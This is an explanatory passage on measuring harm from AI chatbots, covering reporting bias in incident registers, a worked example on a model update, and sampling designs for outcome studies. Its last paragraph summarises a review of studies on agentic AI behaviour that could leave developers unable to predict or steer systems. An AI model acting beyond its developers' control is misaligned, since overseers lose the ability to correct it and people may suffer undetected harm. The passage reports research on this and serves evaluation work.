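*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes three faults in records of this kind. A record may be wrong, it may accurately measure something other than what the analyst wants, or it may cover only some of the people. Greater accuracy fixes only the first fault. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

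Reports of AI incidents would also miss cases, especially harm that follows ordinary replies, because people are more likely to blame a chatbot after a shocking one. At the deployed rates in the chatbot example, 100 cases of harm follow the current model's 2,000 unsafe answers, and 98 follow its 98,000 safe answers. Suppose people report half of the cases that follow unsafe answers but only 5% of those that follow safe ones. A register of incidents would contain about 55 cases, 50 of them after unsafe answers. A company that used this register to calculate the link between unsafe answers and harm would expect the update to reduce harm by 23%, when the true figure is 12%.

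To estimate the link between a model's behaviour and harm properly, a company would have to record which model each person used, how graders rated its answers, how vulnerable the person was beforehand, and what happened to them afterwards. It would need these records for people who got safe answers as well as for those who got unsafe ones. Randomly assigning people to models would make the comparison between models fair. Developers hold the conversations, while hospitals and other services hold most of the data on outcomes, so somebody would have to join the two with the users' consent.

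The company could follow all 2,000 people who got unsafe answers and a random sample of roughly 15,000 who got safe ones. It could then estimate the 5% rate of harm after unsafe answers to within about one percentage point, and put the rate after safe answers between about 0.05% and 0.15%. That would establish that unsafe answers are much more dangerous, but it wouldn't rule out one extra case of harm per 4,000 safe answers, which would cancel the update's benefit. The estimates would also be biased if the people who came to harm were the least likely to answer a follow-up survey.

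Some harms may never produce usable outcome data. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could leave developers unable to predict or steer a system. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and none gave strong grounds for applying its findings to real deployments. The reviewers argue that for the most dangerous behaviours, researchers may have no responsible way to establish such grounds. They add that after a release, people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a cause or recover from them.
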